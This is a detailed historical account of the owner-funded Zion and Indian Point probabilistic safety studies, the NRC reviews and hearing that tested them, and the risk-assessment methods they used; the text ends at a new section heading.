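# The utility-funded risk studies of the Zion and Indian Point reactors, and the government reviews that tested them

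## Reactor accidents, risk calculations and the two sites before 1979

The Zion Probabilistic Safety Study of 1981 and the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study of 1982 estimate how often the reactors at two American power stations might melt down and how many people that might harm. The reactors' owners paid for both. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, was deciding whether plants so close to Chicago and New York should keep running without changes, partly because a petition had asked it to shut Indian Point. National laboratories and NRC staff then checked the studies, and the Indian Point study went before a panel of judges. The two cases are therefore unusually well documented examples of operators paying for estimates of their own plants' danger. The studies' method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), was new, and its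 first large use had already embarrassed the government.

### The two sites

Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electric utility, ran two reactors at Zion, Illinois, on the shore of Lake Michigan. The station was 40 miles north of Chicago, according to a later risk study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Indian Point is on the east bank of the Hudson in Westchester County, about 25 miles north of New York City. Its first reactor shut down in 1974 and is not discussed here. Consolidated Edison, the city's private utility, owned unit 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York, a public body, owned unit 3. All four working reactors were large pressurized water reactors made by Westinghouse.

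What set the sites apart was the number of neighbours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report of the Task Force on Interim Operation of Indian Point* (1980) ranks 111 US reactor sites by nearby population, using the 1970 census:

| Distance from the reactors | Indian Point | Zion | Median of 111 US sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 218,398 | 190,314 | 24,269 |
| 30 miles | 3,984,844 | 1,262,593 | 321,647 |
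| 50 miles | 17,471,479 | 7,083,759 | 948,747 |

Indian Point ranked first in population at every distance, while Zion ranked second at 10 and 50 miles and ninth at 30. Because wind carries a radioactive cloud in one direction, the task force also counted the people in single wedges of the compass, each 22½ degrees wide. By this measure Zion was the worse site within 10 miles, where its most populous wedge held 65,000 people and Indian Point's held 32,000.

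Neither site's population density was extreme by foreign standards, at least close to the reactors. Hanrahan (1980), in *Population Densities Near Reactor Sites Abroad*, told the NRC's commissioners that several German, British and Swiss reactors had more people nearby than Indian Point did. The comparison was quick, and its foreign figures stopped somewhere between 5 and 25 miles out, so it did not show how those sites compared with Indian Point at 50 miles, a radius that includes New York City.

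### How a core melts, and what the containment does

A large reactor of this period held about 100 tons of uranium, sealed in metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long, inside a steel vessel full of water. Splitting uranium atoms heats the water. In a pressurized water reactor, pumps drive this water around a closed loop at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The loop runs through steam generators, where the hot water heats a separate supply of water, which boils and makes steam to turn the turbine. The water in the loop, now cooler, flows back to the core.

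Operators can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of atoms already split go on producing heat as they decay. Heat output drops quickly to a few percent of its operating level and then falls slowly. Two or three percent of the 3,025 megawatts of heat that Indian Point 3 could produce is 60 to 90 megawatts. If nothing carries this heat away, the water boils off and the exposed fuel melts at about 5,000 °F, which is called a core melt.

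The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) sorts the ways a reactor core can melt into two groups. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), water escapes through a broken pipe or another opening, and the core can melt if the emergency pumps fail to replace it. In a transient, the cooling system stays intact, but a disturbance such as a loss of outside power requires the reactor to shut down. The core can then melt if the reactor fails to shut down or if the systems that should remove the decay heat fail. Because each function has backups, a melt nearly always takes several failures in a row.

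A reactor core can melt without hurting anyone outside the plant. The reactor vessel and most of its cooling system sit inside the containment, a steel-lined concrete building whose walls at Indian Point were 40 inches thick. Melting fuel gives off radioactive gases and particles into this building. Sprays wash some of the material out of the air and more of it settles on walls and floors, so the longer the building holds, the less remains in the air if it fails. Large amounts reach the public only if the containment fails or is bypassed. Steam and gas may raise the pressure until the building breaks, or an explosion may throw a heavy object through the wall. The molten core may also eat through the concrete floor, which takes longer and leaves much of the material trapped in the soil. In a bypass, a pipe that leads from the reactor system to equipment outside the containment breaks, and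 coolant and radioactive material can escape without being released into the building.

### The three questions and the three levels

A PRA examines this long chain of failures to answer three questions, which GAO's *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983) lists as what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened.

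Analysts carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in up to three levels. Level one analyzes the plant to estimate how often the core would melt. Level two adds how and when the containment would fail and what would escape. Level three adds how the weather would carry the material to people living nearby, and estimates the resulting deaths, illnesses and costs. Only a level-three study estimates risk to the public. A study at any level may include or leave out "external events" such as earthquakes, floods and fires. GAO's auditors considered a PRA incomplete without them, though they also thought analyses of these events were less certain than the rest.

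The plant analysis uses two kinds of diagram. One of them, the event tree, starts from a single initiating event and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. GAO's auditors printed a small example for a broken pipe. After the break, the reactor must shut down, then either pump A or pump B must inject emergency water, and then another system must remove the decay heat. The tree has six endings, and two of them are harmless.

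Take the path on which both pumps fail, with numbers invented for the purpose. Suppose the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each pump fails on 1 demand in 100. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the path has a frequency of

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year.

If both pumps depend on the same cooling water, whatever stopped pump A may well have stopped pump B too, so the chance that B fails *when A has already failed* might be 1 in 10. The estimate for the path then rises tenfold, to 1 in a million, although neither pump has become less reliable. Much of the skill in a PRA lies in finding such shared weaknesses, and an analyst who misses one underestimates the risk.

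The core melt frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the melting paths from all the initiating events. The later levels of the analysis multiply each path's frequency by further probabilities. If the containment failed in 1 of every 20 melts of this kind, the path would produce a large release once in 20 million years. The analyst would then consider the wind direction.

Analysts use fault trees to estimate figures such as the 1 in 100 for a pump, because plants rarely have records of a whole safety system failing but do have records of valves that stuck and motors that did not start. A fault tree works backward from a system's failure through every combination of smaller faults that could cause it, including human mistakes, until it reaches parts for which somebody has data. Where nobody has data, the analysts use their judgment. GAO's auditors warned that two equally competent teams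 could study the same plant and get substantially different results, and that the lack of a standard method let analysts choose techniques that slanted the outcome. Standard rules would only partly reduce these differences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* of 1984 warns that even analysts with the same data and assumptions might differ by a factor of three or more on core melt frequency.

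### Frequencies and risk curves

Risk studies give results per reactor-year, meaning per reactor per year of operation. A core melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year means that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year, or about 1 in 250 over a 40-year life. Across 100 such reactors, there would be one melt a century on average. In 1975 nobody could check such a figure against experience, because American commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years in total.

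Because harm varies from accident to accident, analysts plot it as a curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the height of the curve shows how often an accident kills *at least* that many people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force illustrated this with a 300-seat airliner that flies one-third full, two-thirds full and completely full equally often. If everyone aboard dies in a crash, every crash kills at least 100 people, two in three kill at least 200, and one in three kills 300. The curve therefore steps down to the right, with a thin tail beyond 300 for the rare crashes that also kill people on the ground.

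The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year, which here is the crash frequency times 200. Reactor curves usually have scales on which each step is a factor of ten. This fits a very wide range onto one page, but it makes real differences look small, and readers can no longer judge the area by eye.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The government paid for the first full PRA of commercial reactors. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) existed, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. About 60 people, plus consultants, worked on it for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. Rasmussen was formally independent of the agency's operating and regulatory branches, but some officials wanted to use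 the method to prove that reactors were safe, according to a short history by the NRC. Others were nervous. The agency's Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They then modelled 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. They estimated that most melts would cause no early deaths, meaning deaths soon after a high dose rather than from cancer years later. They put the chance of an accident with 10 or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one with 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. The executive summary compared these figures with everyday dangers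 and said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a falling meteor to kill 1,000 people.

In response to strong criticism of the study, the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977 to review it. The group's verdict was mixed. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the logic of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. Frank von Hippel, one of the group's seven members, doubted that these methods could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

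The reviewers were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had applied the method. They found that the data were inadequate, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. The executive summary, which was the part the public and policymakers read, did not sufficiently convey how uncertain the probabilities were. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded.

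Yet Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Some of the study's choices raised the figure, such as giving operators no credit for improvising solutions, and others lowered it, such as a weak treatment of failures with a common cause. They were sure, however, that the study's margins of error were far too narrow. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed when an interviewer asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

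In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commissioners wrote, in a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International, that they did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. The study had been presented to the public with more confidence than its contents justified, even though the government had paid for it and an independent director had led it. Expert reviewers had accepted the reasoning behind its method but not its final numbers, and the three owners of the Zion and Indian Point reactors would later use that method.

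### What a dense population changes

The number of people living near a reactor enters the risk calculation only at level three, where it multiplies the harm from any radioactive release. It does not affect how often pumps and valves fail. To isolate the effect of population, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force in 1980 took an updated WASH-1400 model of the Surry reactor, raised its power to that of Indian Point 3, and modelled it at six sites. The task force kept the chance of a melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and used the same set of weather patterns for every site. Palisades, in Michigan, represented an average American site.

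| The same reactor at | Expected early deaths per year | Expected early injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 0.00029 | 0.0012 |
| Zion | 0.0047 | 0.012 |
| Indian Point | 0.0061 | 0.015 |

These averages are tiny because they spread rare disasters over many years without one. The task force estimated that only about 6 percent of core melts at Indian Point would give anyone outside the plant a lethal dose. But if one person received such a dose, a thousand probably would. For the rarest accidents, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, the estimate for Indian Point was 10,000 or more early deaths.

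New York City had almost no effect on that last number. Lethal doses reach about 10 miles, so early deaths depend on the towns around the plant, and on this measure Indian Point and Zion were nearly alike. The city does affect the number of radiation injuries, which can occur out to about 50 miles. Cancer deaths depend on the population within some 200 miles, which is similar from site to site, so expected cancer deaths at Indian Point were only twice those at Palisades.

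The task force attached large uncertainties to all its absolute estimates. Its comparison between sites is more reliable, because most errors in the reactor model would affect every site alike. The task force estimated that the risk of early death at Indian Point was about 20 times that at a typical site. To reduce that risk to the typical level without relocating residents, the owners would have needed a plant that released its radioactive material one-twentieth as often.

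## Why the utilities commissioned the studies, 1979 to 1981

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve and part of its core melted. Until then, the NRC had licensed reactors by requiring each plant to withstand a fixed set of accidents, called the "design basis". Core melts were outside that set, in a category called Class 9 that the NRC largely ignored in licensing reviews. The NRC later wrote that the accident underlined the need to change its policies on serious accidents.

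That September the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of reactor safety, petitioned the NRC to shut the two working reactors at Indian Point and decommission the closed one. *UCS Petition on Indian Point* (Chilk 1979) told Harold Denton, the director of reactor regulation, that the commissioners had decided to treat the petition as a request for enforcement action, which he would have to rule on. UCS argued that the plants broke some NRC rules and that nobody had a workable plan to evacuate the area. It quoted Robert Ryan, the NRC's director of state programs, who had called the site "insane" and a nightmare for emergency planners.

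### The request of December 1979

Zion became involved on 5 December 1979, when NRC officials called the three owners, Commonwealth Edison, Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, to a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland. According to the owners' *Indian Point and Zion Near Site Study* (1980), the officials planned to review how well every plant could limit the danger from a core melt. They wanted to start with Zion and Indian Point because these plants had the most people living nearby, though they did not think them less safe than others. The owners had 60 days to report on ways to reduce the effects of a severe accident, ways to make one less likely, and possible interim steps.

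George Klopp of Commonwealth Edison described the same request in an article preserved with the NRC's *Daily Highlight* (1982). According to Klopp, the agency wanted the owners to evaluate new equipment for full core melts "irrespective of their likelihood" and to consider at least two devices, the core ladle and the filtered vent.

Both devices would be used after the core had melted. A core ladle sits under the reactor vessel and catches the molten debris so that it cannot melt through the concrete floor. A filtered vent releases steam and gas from the containment through a filter before the pressure can break the building, which means accepting a small, filtered release to avoid a large one. Commonwealth Edison also looked at ways to control hydrogen and at modifying Zion's diesel-driven containment spray, which might hold the pressure down without any release.

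UCS saw vents and ladles as a way to give people more time to leave. The New York Public Interest Research Group said that emptying the Bronx would take two weeks, that a disaster at Indian Point would allow a day and a half, and that a device to catch the core would extend that to four and a half days. On those figures, the device would have helped people near the plant far more than people in the Bronx.

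NRC staff worked on the hardware for nearly two years. In November 1981 they published NUREG-0850, a preliminary assessment of core melts at the two stations and of strategies for limiting their effects, which the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists among its references. In September 1980, Meyer had told a superior in *Update of Zion/Indian Point Action* (1980) that the staff had widened the previous winter's approach to include each plant's own probability of a core melt. This change bears on the utilities' motive because a risk study addresses a different question from the one Klopp says the agency first asked. Once likelihood counted, the owners could go beyond showing whether a vent could be built and what it would do, and argue that the accident was too rare to justify one. The NRC staff, and not only the owners, brought likelihood into the discussion.

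### The owners' first answer

The owners replied on 20 February 1980 with a quick study by Westinghouse Offshore Power Systems, part of the company that had made the reactors. The analysts started from the accident sequences that had contributed most to the risk in the Reactor Safety Study and adjusted them for differences in the plants. One adjustment raised the estimated risk because the same pumps at Zion and Indian Point served the core and the containment sprays late in an accident, so one failure could disable both.

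Other adjustments lowered the estimated risk. The analysts removed a sequence in which a small pipe break and a failure of the sprays led to a core melt, because these plants also had fans to cool the containment. They also removed accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down, because Westinghouse had analyzed them and found no core melt. Finally, they cut the estimated chance that a steam explosion would break the containment, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for large pipe breaks and by a factor of 100 for several other accidents.

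Commonwealth Edison, Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York told the NRC "with a great deal of confidence" that Zion and Indian Point posed no more risk than plants with fewer people living nearby. They also said that the work needed much more refinement before anyone could reasonably make major decisions. The two statements seem somewhat inconsistent, but both favoured waiting before installing anything expensive. The refinement was to come from a detailed risk study of each plant.

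### Denton's orders

The commissioners had meanwhile authorized Denton's orders on 6 February 1980, according to the NRC's *Solicitation of Comment on Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1980), and on 11 February he granted the petition in part and denied it in part. He let the Indian Point reactors run under extra conditions. The owners had to limit power so that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,000 °F after a large pipe break, hold output steady instead of following demand, and keep at least two senior operators in the control room. Further measures, including more training and special tests of the diesel generators, had deadlines of up to six months. The NRC told a New York congressman that these conditions were part of the reason Denton did not order a shutdown. On 29 February he sent Commonwealth Edison a similar order for Zion.

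UCS objected that some of the safety features Denton credited to Indian Point merely made up for bad welds and leaky valves. It also pointed out that his order required only a review of vents and ladles, with no commitment to install them.

### The task force and its two comparisons

*Indian Point Special Proceeding* (Plaine, 1983) explains that the commissioners neither affirmed Denton's decision nor set it aside. On 30 May 1980 they announced a four-part plan. The Commission would collect comments on what a panel of judges should ask, and the panel would then hold a hearing on Indian Point's long-term safety. A separate proceeding would deal with reactor sites in densely populated areas in general, and a task force would report quickly on whether the Indian Point reactors should run in the meantime.

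The Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force, which had put the site's risk of early death at about 20 times the typical level, then made a second comparison, keeping the site fixed and changing the reactor:

| Reactor design, placed at Indian Point | Severe core damage per 100,000 reactor-years | Expected early deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | 3 | 0.017 |
| Surry | 6 | 0.0061 |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | 4 | 0.0027 |
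| Indian Point before the 1980 changes | 3 | 0.00063 |
| Indian Point after the 1980 changes | 1 | 0.00022 |

With the changes in place, Indian Point's design came out nearly 30 times less dangerous than Surry's. A lower chance of core damage accounts for a factor of six, and the remaining factor of about five implies that the task force expected less harm from each melt. The task force took the site as roughly ten times worse than typical and the design as roughly ten times better, so it concluded that an Indian Point reactor posed about the same overall risk as a typical reactor on a typical site.

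The design half of that calculation was much weaker than the site half. No exhaustive risk analysis of Indian Point existed, so the staff had briefly surveyed the plants for weak points such as a single valve or a single human error, borrowed data from other studies and relied heavily on the reviewer's judgment. They thought their risk curves might be wrong by a factor of 10 for the more likely accidents and perhaps 100 for the rarest. The conclusion that the design and site effects cancelled out was therefore at least as uncertain as the design estimate. The task force also noted that its calculation treated a rare large disaster as equal to a more frequent small one, and that the public might reasonably want extra protection against the large one.

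The task force's findings were enough for the commissioners to vote unanimously, on 15 July 1980, to let the plants run while the judges took evidence. Within days the owners asked them to cancel the hearing, arguing that the task force had shown Indian Point to be no worse than a typical plant. The Commission refused, writing that the task force had worked fast and had not disclosed its detailed methods and data, and that the hearing would test its findings.

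### The questions for the Licensing Board

The commissioners struggled to say what result would make them close the plants. The owners objected to defending themselves against a standard that nobody had stated. In the NRC's *Discussion on Indian Point* (1980), a transcript of the meeting on 17 July, the agency's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, replied that the proceeding was an investigation in the unusual form of a trial and did not need a stated standard.

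Eight days later, the commissioners discussed how to judge Indian Point's risk. In the transcript, also titled *Discussion on Indian Point* (NRC, 1980), Commissioner Joseph Hendrie proposed asking whether a person living near Indian Point ran a substantially greater risk than people near other plants. Peter Bradford wanted to count the harm to society as well, because an accident could leave land uninhabitable even if everyone escaped. He also noted that if Indian Point proved four times as risky as other sites, the Commission would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

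They were still divided in December. Bickwit (1980), in *Redraft of Indian Point Order*, set out competing versions, one of which would have based the decision on whether Indian Point's risks were "significantly" above those elsewhere. The final wording, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of 8 January 1981 (CLI-81-1), was looser. The decision would depend mainly on "how extreme" the risks were beside those of other operating plants. The commissioners gave the Licensing Board a year to answer seven questions:

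1. What risk do serious accidents at units 2 and 3 pose, including accidents beyond the design basis, before and after the improvements covered by questions 2 and 4?
2. How much safer will the measures in Denton's order make the plants? (Parties could propose other measures here.)
3. How well do state and local emergency plans meet federal guidelines, and how many hours' warning would an evacuation of one quarter of the 10-mile circle need?
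4. What improvements in emergency planning are likely soon, and what else should officials do?
5. How do Indian Point's risks compare with the range of risks from other licensed plants?
6. What would closing one or both units mean for energy, the environment and the economy?
7. Does the Governor of New York wish to take an official position on the plants' future?

Answering the first and fifth questions required a risk calculation. The commissioners acknowledged the uncertainties that Lewis's group had described, but thought risk assessment was the best available way to make an objective comparison.

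On 18 September 1981 the commissioners amended their instructions (CLI-81-23). Anyone who described a possible release of radioactive material now had to discuss its probability "for the specific Indian Point plants", according to a later filing by the Power Authority of the State of New York. The opponents therefore needed plant-specific probabilities, and the most detailed ones would come from the study that the owners were paying for.

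### What closing the plants would have cost

If Indian Point had shut down, oil would probably have replaced its power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force put the extra fuel bill at up to $42 million a month, or about $500 million a year. The Power Authority claimed that a shutdown would cost customers $700 million in 1980 alone. Dean Corren of the Greater New York Council on Energy, who wanted the plants shut, estimated the cost at $2 to $4 a month for an average household.

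Congress's audit agency examined the other station in GAO's *Economic Impact Of Closing Zion Nuclear Facility* (1981). Zion produced 19 percent of Commonwealth Edison's electricity in 1980, at 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 2.5 cents for coal and 6.4 cents for oil. Without it, production costs would rise by $313 million in the first year, nearly a tenth of what the company had collected from customers in 1980. The company's spare capacity could fall as low as 0.6 percent, when it considered 15 percent necessary for reliable service. GAO also estimated how much more revenue the company would need:

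| | Zion closed | Zion limited to 70 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| Per year, 1981 to 1986 | $47 to $356 million | $54 to $91 million |
| Total, 1981 to 2000 | $16.6 to $18.2 billion | $4.3 to $5.3 billion |

The long-term totals look so large partly because they include future inflation and the construction of replacement plants. GAO devised the scenarios, but the totals also depend on the operator, Commonwealth Edison, which ran the scenarios on a computer program to project production costs. State regulators would have decided how much of the bill the company could pass on to its customers.

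Keeping Zion open also cost money. GAO counted about $70 million in planned spending on safety changes and emergency preparedness over the next few years, and warned that new NRC requirements could add substantially to that total. An order to install vents or ladles would have been one such requirement.

### The contractors and their purposes

Work on the detailed studies began in January 1980, although in February the owners still described them to the NRC as future work. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, a nuclear consulting firm, led the work. Westinghouse took part, as did Fauske and Associates, specialists in the physics of severe accidents.

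The lead contractor, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, presented its progress on 23 June 1980 in the slides *Zion/Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment Study Review Board Meeting* (1980). The slides give three purposes for the work: to quantify the risk to health and property, to provide a basis for judging how plant modifications and emergency planning would change that risk, and to train people in the method. The firm reported that the work was 56 percent complete and expected to finish in September. The event trees and fault trees were nearly done, but putting numbers into them was only 10 percent complete, so the September date was optimistic. The Zion study came out in 1981 and the Indian Point study in March 1982.

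Commonwealth Edison gave the NRC a further reason for the study in *Implementation of Six Month Confirmatory Order Items* (1980). Denton's order for Zion had required the company to examine how selected equipment might fail. The company supplied a table of failures in the reactor's cooling system and argued that a full risk assessment was the proper way to judge their importance. It added that NRC staff were already reviewing the study in detail as it progressed. Klopp likewise presented the finished study as an answer to the NRC's staff, and listed the evaluation of new safety equipment among the study's original purposes.

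These documented motives do not include avoiding a shutdown or an order to install vents, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that the owners also wanted the studies for this purpose. They had a great deal of money at stake, they had declared their plants no riskier than others before the detailed work was done, and they used the task force's favourable estimate against the hearing as soon as they had it. The owners had planned the studies before the Commission announced the hearing, so it cannot have prompted them, though it did give them a new use.

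Some evidence suggests that the owners wanted more than a reassuring number, since the Westinghouse study had already given them one with far less effort. A detailed search for each plant's weak points could reveal something expensive to fix, and because NRC staff were following the Zion work, Zion's owner would have found it hard to keep such a discovery secret.

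## How the studies calculated risk

While work on the two studies was under way, John Garrick of the lead contractor and the consultant Stanley Kaplan published the definition of risk that the analysts were using. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned the three questions of a PRA into the columns of a table. Each row holds a scenario s, its likelihood p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

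R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

They objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of killing one person and a yearly chance of 1 in a million of killing 10,000 both come to 0.01 deaths a year, but hardly anybody would regard them as the same risk. An analyst can sort the table by severity and add up the likelihoods from the worst row upward to produce a risk curve, which distinguishes the two cases.

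### Probability of frequency

To express how sure analysts are of a risk curve, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability, two ideas that people often call by the same name. A *frequency* is a quantity in the world, the count that would result from a long run of trials, even an imaginary one. If Zion could run unchanged for millions of years, its pipes would break some definite number of times per thousand years. A *probability* is a number that expresses a person's degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick fixed its scale with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning is as confident that it will win as they are of drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

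Since nobody knows the true frequency of a core melt, the analysts assigned probabilities to its possible values. They might be 50 percent sure that it is below 1 in 10,000 per year and 90 percent sure that it is below 1 in 2,000. Kaplan and Garrick called this a "probability of frequency". The analysts did the same for the frequency of each number of deaths, which replaced the single risk curve with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence.

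The Indian Point owners, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison, published curves for 10, 50 and 90 percent confidence in their *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982). The study's overview calls the 50 percent value the "best estimate" and the 90 percent value the "upper bound". It describes the frequency to general readers as "almost certain" not to exceed the upper bound, although the analysts put the chance that it did at 1 in 10.

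On this definition, a risk estimate depends partly on what the people making it know. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, and gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have called it safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They also held that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same curves, which would make the estimate objective in that sense.

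That second claim is true of ideal reasoners, but it is little help in practice, because much of the evidence in a PRA is engineering judgment that two teams will not share. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the Zion analysis for the NRC. In *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, published in 1984, they questioned whether one group's beliefs, however carefully updated, are worth much to people who do not hold them. There is more reason to ask this when the plant's owner has chosen the group.

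### From initiating event to plant damage state

More than 50 people worked on the Indian Point study, which fills 12 volumes and about 6,000 pages. The analysts first needed a list of initiating events, the disturbances that could begin a release of radioactive material. In an article about the Zion study, Klopp wrote that the team searched the plant's safety report and operating records, brainstormed, and drew a "master logic diagram", which works backward from a release to the events that could begin it. The team found nearly 60 possible events and sorted them into 13 groups, each with its own event tree.

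Because so many safety systems depend on electric power, the Zion analysts calculated each tree separately for eight states of the power supply, such as all circuits live or only some. If two pumps run off the same dead circuit, both count as lost. The trees produced frequencies for nearly 10,000 possible routes to a core melt.

The Indian Point analysts generated hundreds of thousands of scenarios and grouped the ones that ended in a core melt into 21 plant damage states. A plant damage state describes the demands on the containment in terms of the conditions in the reactor vessel, how the core melts, and whether the fan coolers and sprays are working. Zion's analysts also used 21 states, which they labelled with short codes. For example, SLF means a small LOCA (S), a late melt (L) and working fans (F). TEFC means a transient and an early melt with both fans and sprays working, and V covers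 accidents that bypass the containment.

The owners' model of Indian Point included nine changes to the plants, some of which they were still carrying out. The owners had decided on six of them during the study, and the other three were earlier commitments to the NRC. The changes included a new test of two valves in the residual heat removal system and new power connections for the pumps that supply fuel to unit 2's diesel generators. The published frequencies therefore describe the plants with all nine changes complete.

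### From damage state to deaths and injuries

Each plant damage state was the starting point for a second set of event trees, which covered the containment. The branches in these trees mostly concerned physical events rather than equipment, such as whether there was water under the reactor vessel when it failed or whether hydrogen burned. The 12 containment event trees for Indian Point had more than 12,000 end points in total. Klopp wrote that a tree for Zion had 19 questions in roughly chronological order. One was whether the pressure had exceeded what the building could withstand, which engineers estimated at 149 pounds per square inch.

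The analysts set the probabilities at each branch using computer simulations, experiments, published research and their own judgment. Where they felt sure of the outcome, they gave the unlikely branch a token probability, usually 1 in 10,000, with no range of uncertainty. Lentine (1982) defended the practice in *Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, a set of Commonwealth Edison's replies to reviewers. The company had raised all the token values together and found that the risk from accidents starting inside the plant changed little until the values approached 1 in 100. This test addresses the possibility that the analysts were somewhat overconfident, but not the possibility that they had picked the wrong branch as the unlikely one.

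The Indian Point analysts sorted the 12,000 end points into 13 release categories, each defined by the amount and timing of the release. They worked out the health effects of only six, after rough calculations showed that the other seven were both rare and mild.

A series of computer programs called CRACIT did most of the last stage. It was a modified version of CRAC, which Rasmussen's team had used for the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). From a given release and weather record, CRACIT calculates where the cloud goes in each period and how much radiation people in its path receive, allowing for evacuation. It then converts the doses into health effects. The study reported five measures:

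- deaths within seven years of exposure
- injuries within seven years that do not end in death
- thyroid cancers
- deaths from other cancers, usually 2 to 30 years after exposure
- the total dose to the population, in man-rem, from which others could estimate genetic effects

The same release can do no harm or a great deal, depending on the wind, so the results for each release category give the chance of killing at least one person and the chance of killing at least 100. GAO found that the analysts had used judgment to set the uncertainty in these results, after trying different accident conditions. Reviewers later disputed CRACIT's predictions.

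### Multiplying the stages

Kaplan (1982), in *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, pointed out that an event tree can be written as a matrix, a table of the chances of passing from each starting state to each end state. At Zion, the frequencies of the 13 groups of initiating events made up a row of 13 numbers. The plant matrix had 13 rows and 21 columns, one for each plant damage state, and the containment matrix had 21 rows and 11 columns, because the Zion team used 11 release categories where the Indian Point team used 13. Five more matrices, one for each health effect, completed the chain:

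risk = initiating events × plant matrix × containment matrix × site matrix

A small example with invented numbers has two initiating events and two plant damage states:

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Chance of a melt with containment cooling | Chance of a melt without containment cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe break | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Loss of outside power | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

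Multiplying each frequency by the chances in its row and adding down the columns gives

with cooling: 0.01 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00003 per year

without cooling: 0.01 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year.

The core melt frequency is the sum, 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000 years. Now suppose that a large release follows 1 percent of the melts with cooling and 20 percent of those without:

0.00003 × 0.01 + 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.0000023 per year.

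If the weather is bad enough for such a release to kill at least 100 people one time in ten, accidents that deadly have a frequency of 0.00000023 per year, or about once in 4 million years.

In this example, melts with cooling make up three-quarters of all melts but cause only 13 percent of the large releases. Pipe breaks and losses of outside power each cause half of the melts, but the power losses cause 91 percent of the large releases, so an owner who wanted fewer deaths would work on the power supply. The matrices make it easy to trace a result back to its causes in this way and to test a change. To see what a filtered vent would do, for example, an analyst alters only the containment matrix.

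This convenience depends on the assumption that accidents grouped together are alike. Once an accident has entered a plant damage state, the calculation ignores how it got there and treats it like every other accident in that state. The same happens at the release categories, which is why Pickard, Lowe and Garrick called them a "pinch point" in slides shown in 1980. If an analyst has grouped accidents that really differ, the multiplication will not reveal the mistake.

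In the studies, each entry was a probability curve rather than a single number. The Zion analysts replaced each curve with a few separate values, each with its own probability, and combined the values pair by pair. Suppose a pipe breaks either once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years, the backup fails either 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 100, and the analysts think the two possibilities equally likely in each case. The four combinations give a melt frequency of once in 1,000 years with a probability of 25 percent, once in 10,000 years with 50 percent, and once in 100,000 years with 25 percent.

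The median here is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 3,300 because the worst combination contributes most of the average. For this reason, Lentine argued that the mean is a poor measure of risk and that people should learn to look at the whole curve. That is good advice, but anyone who must give a single probability of an accident next year needs the mean frequency. Kaplan and Garrick derive this themselves, using coin tosses.

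### Updating the failure rates

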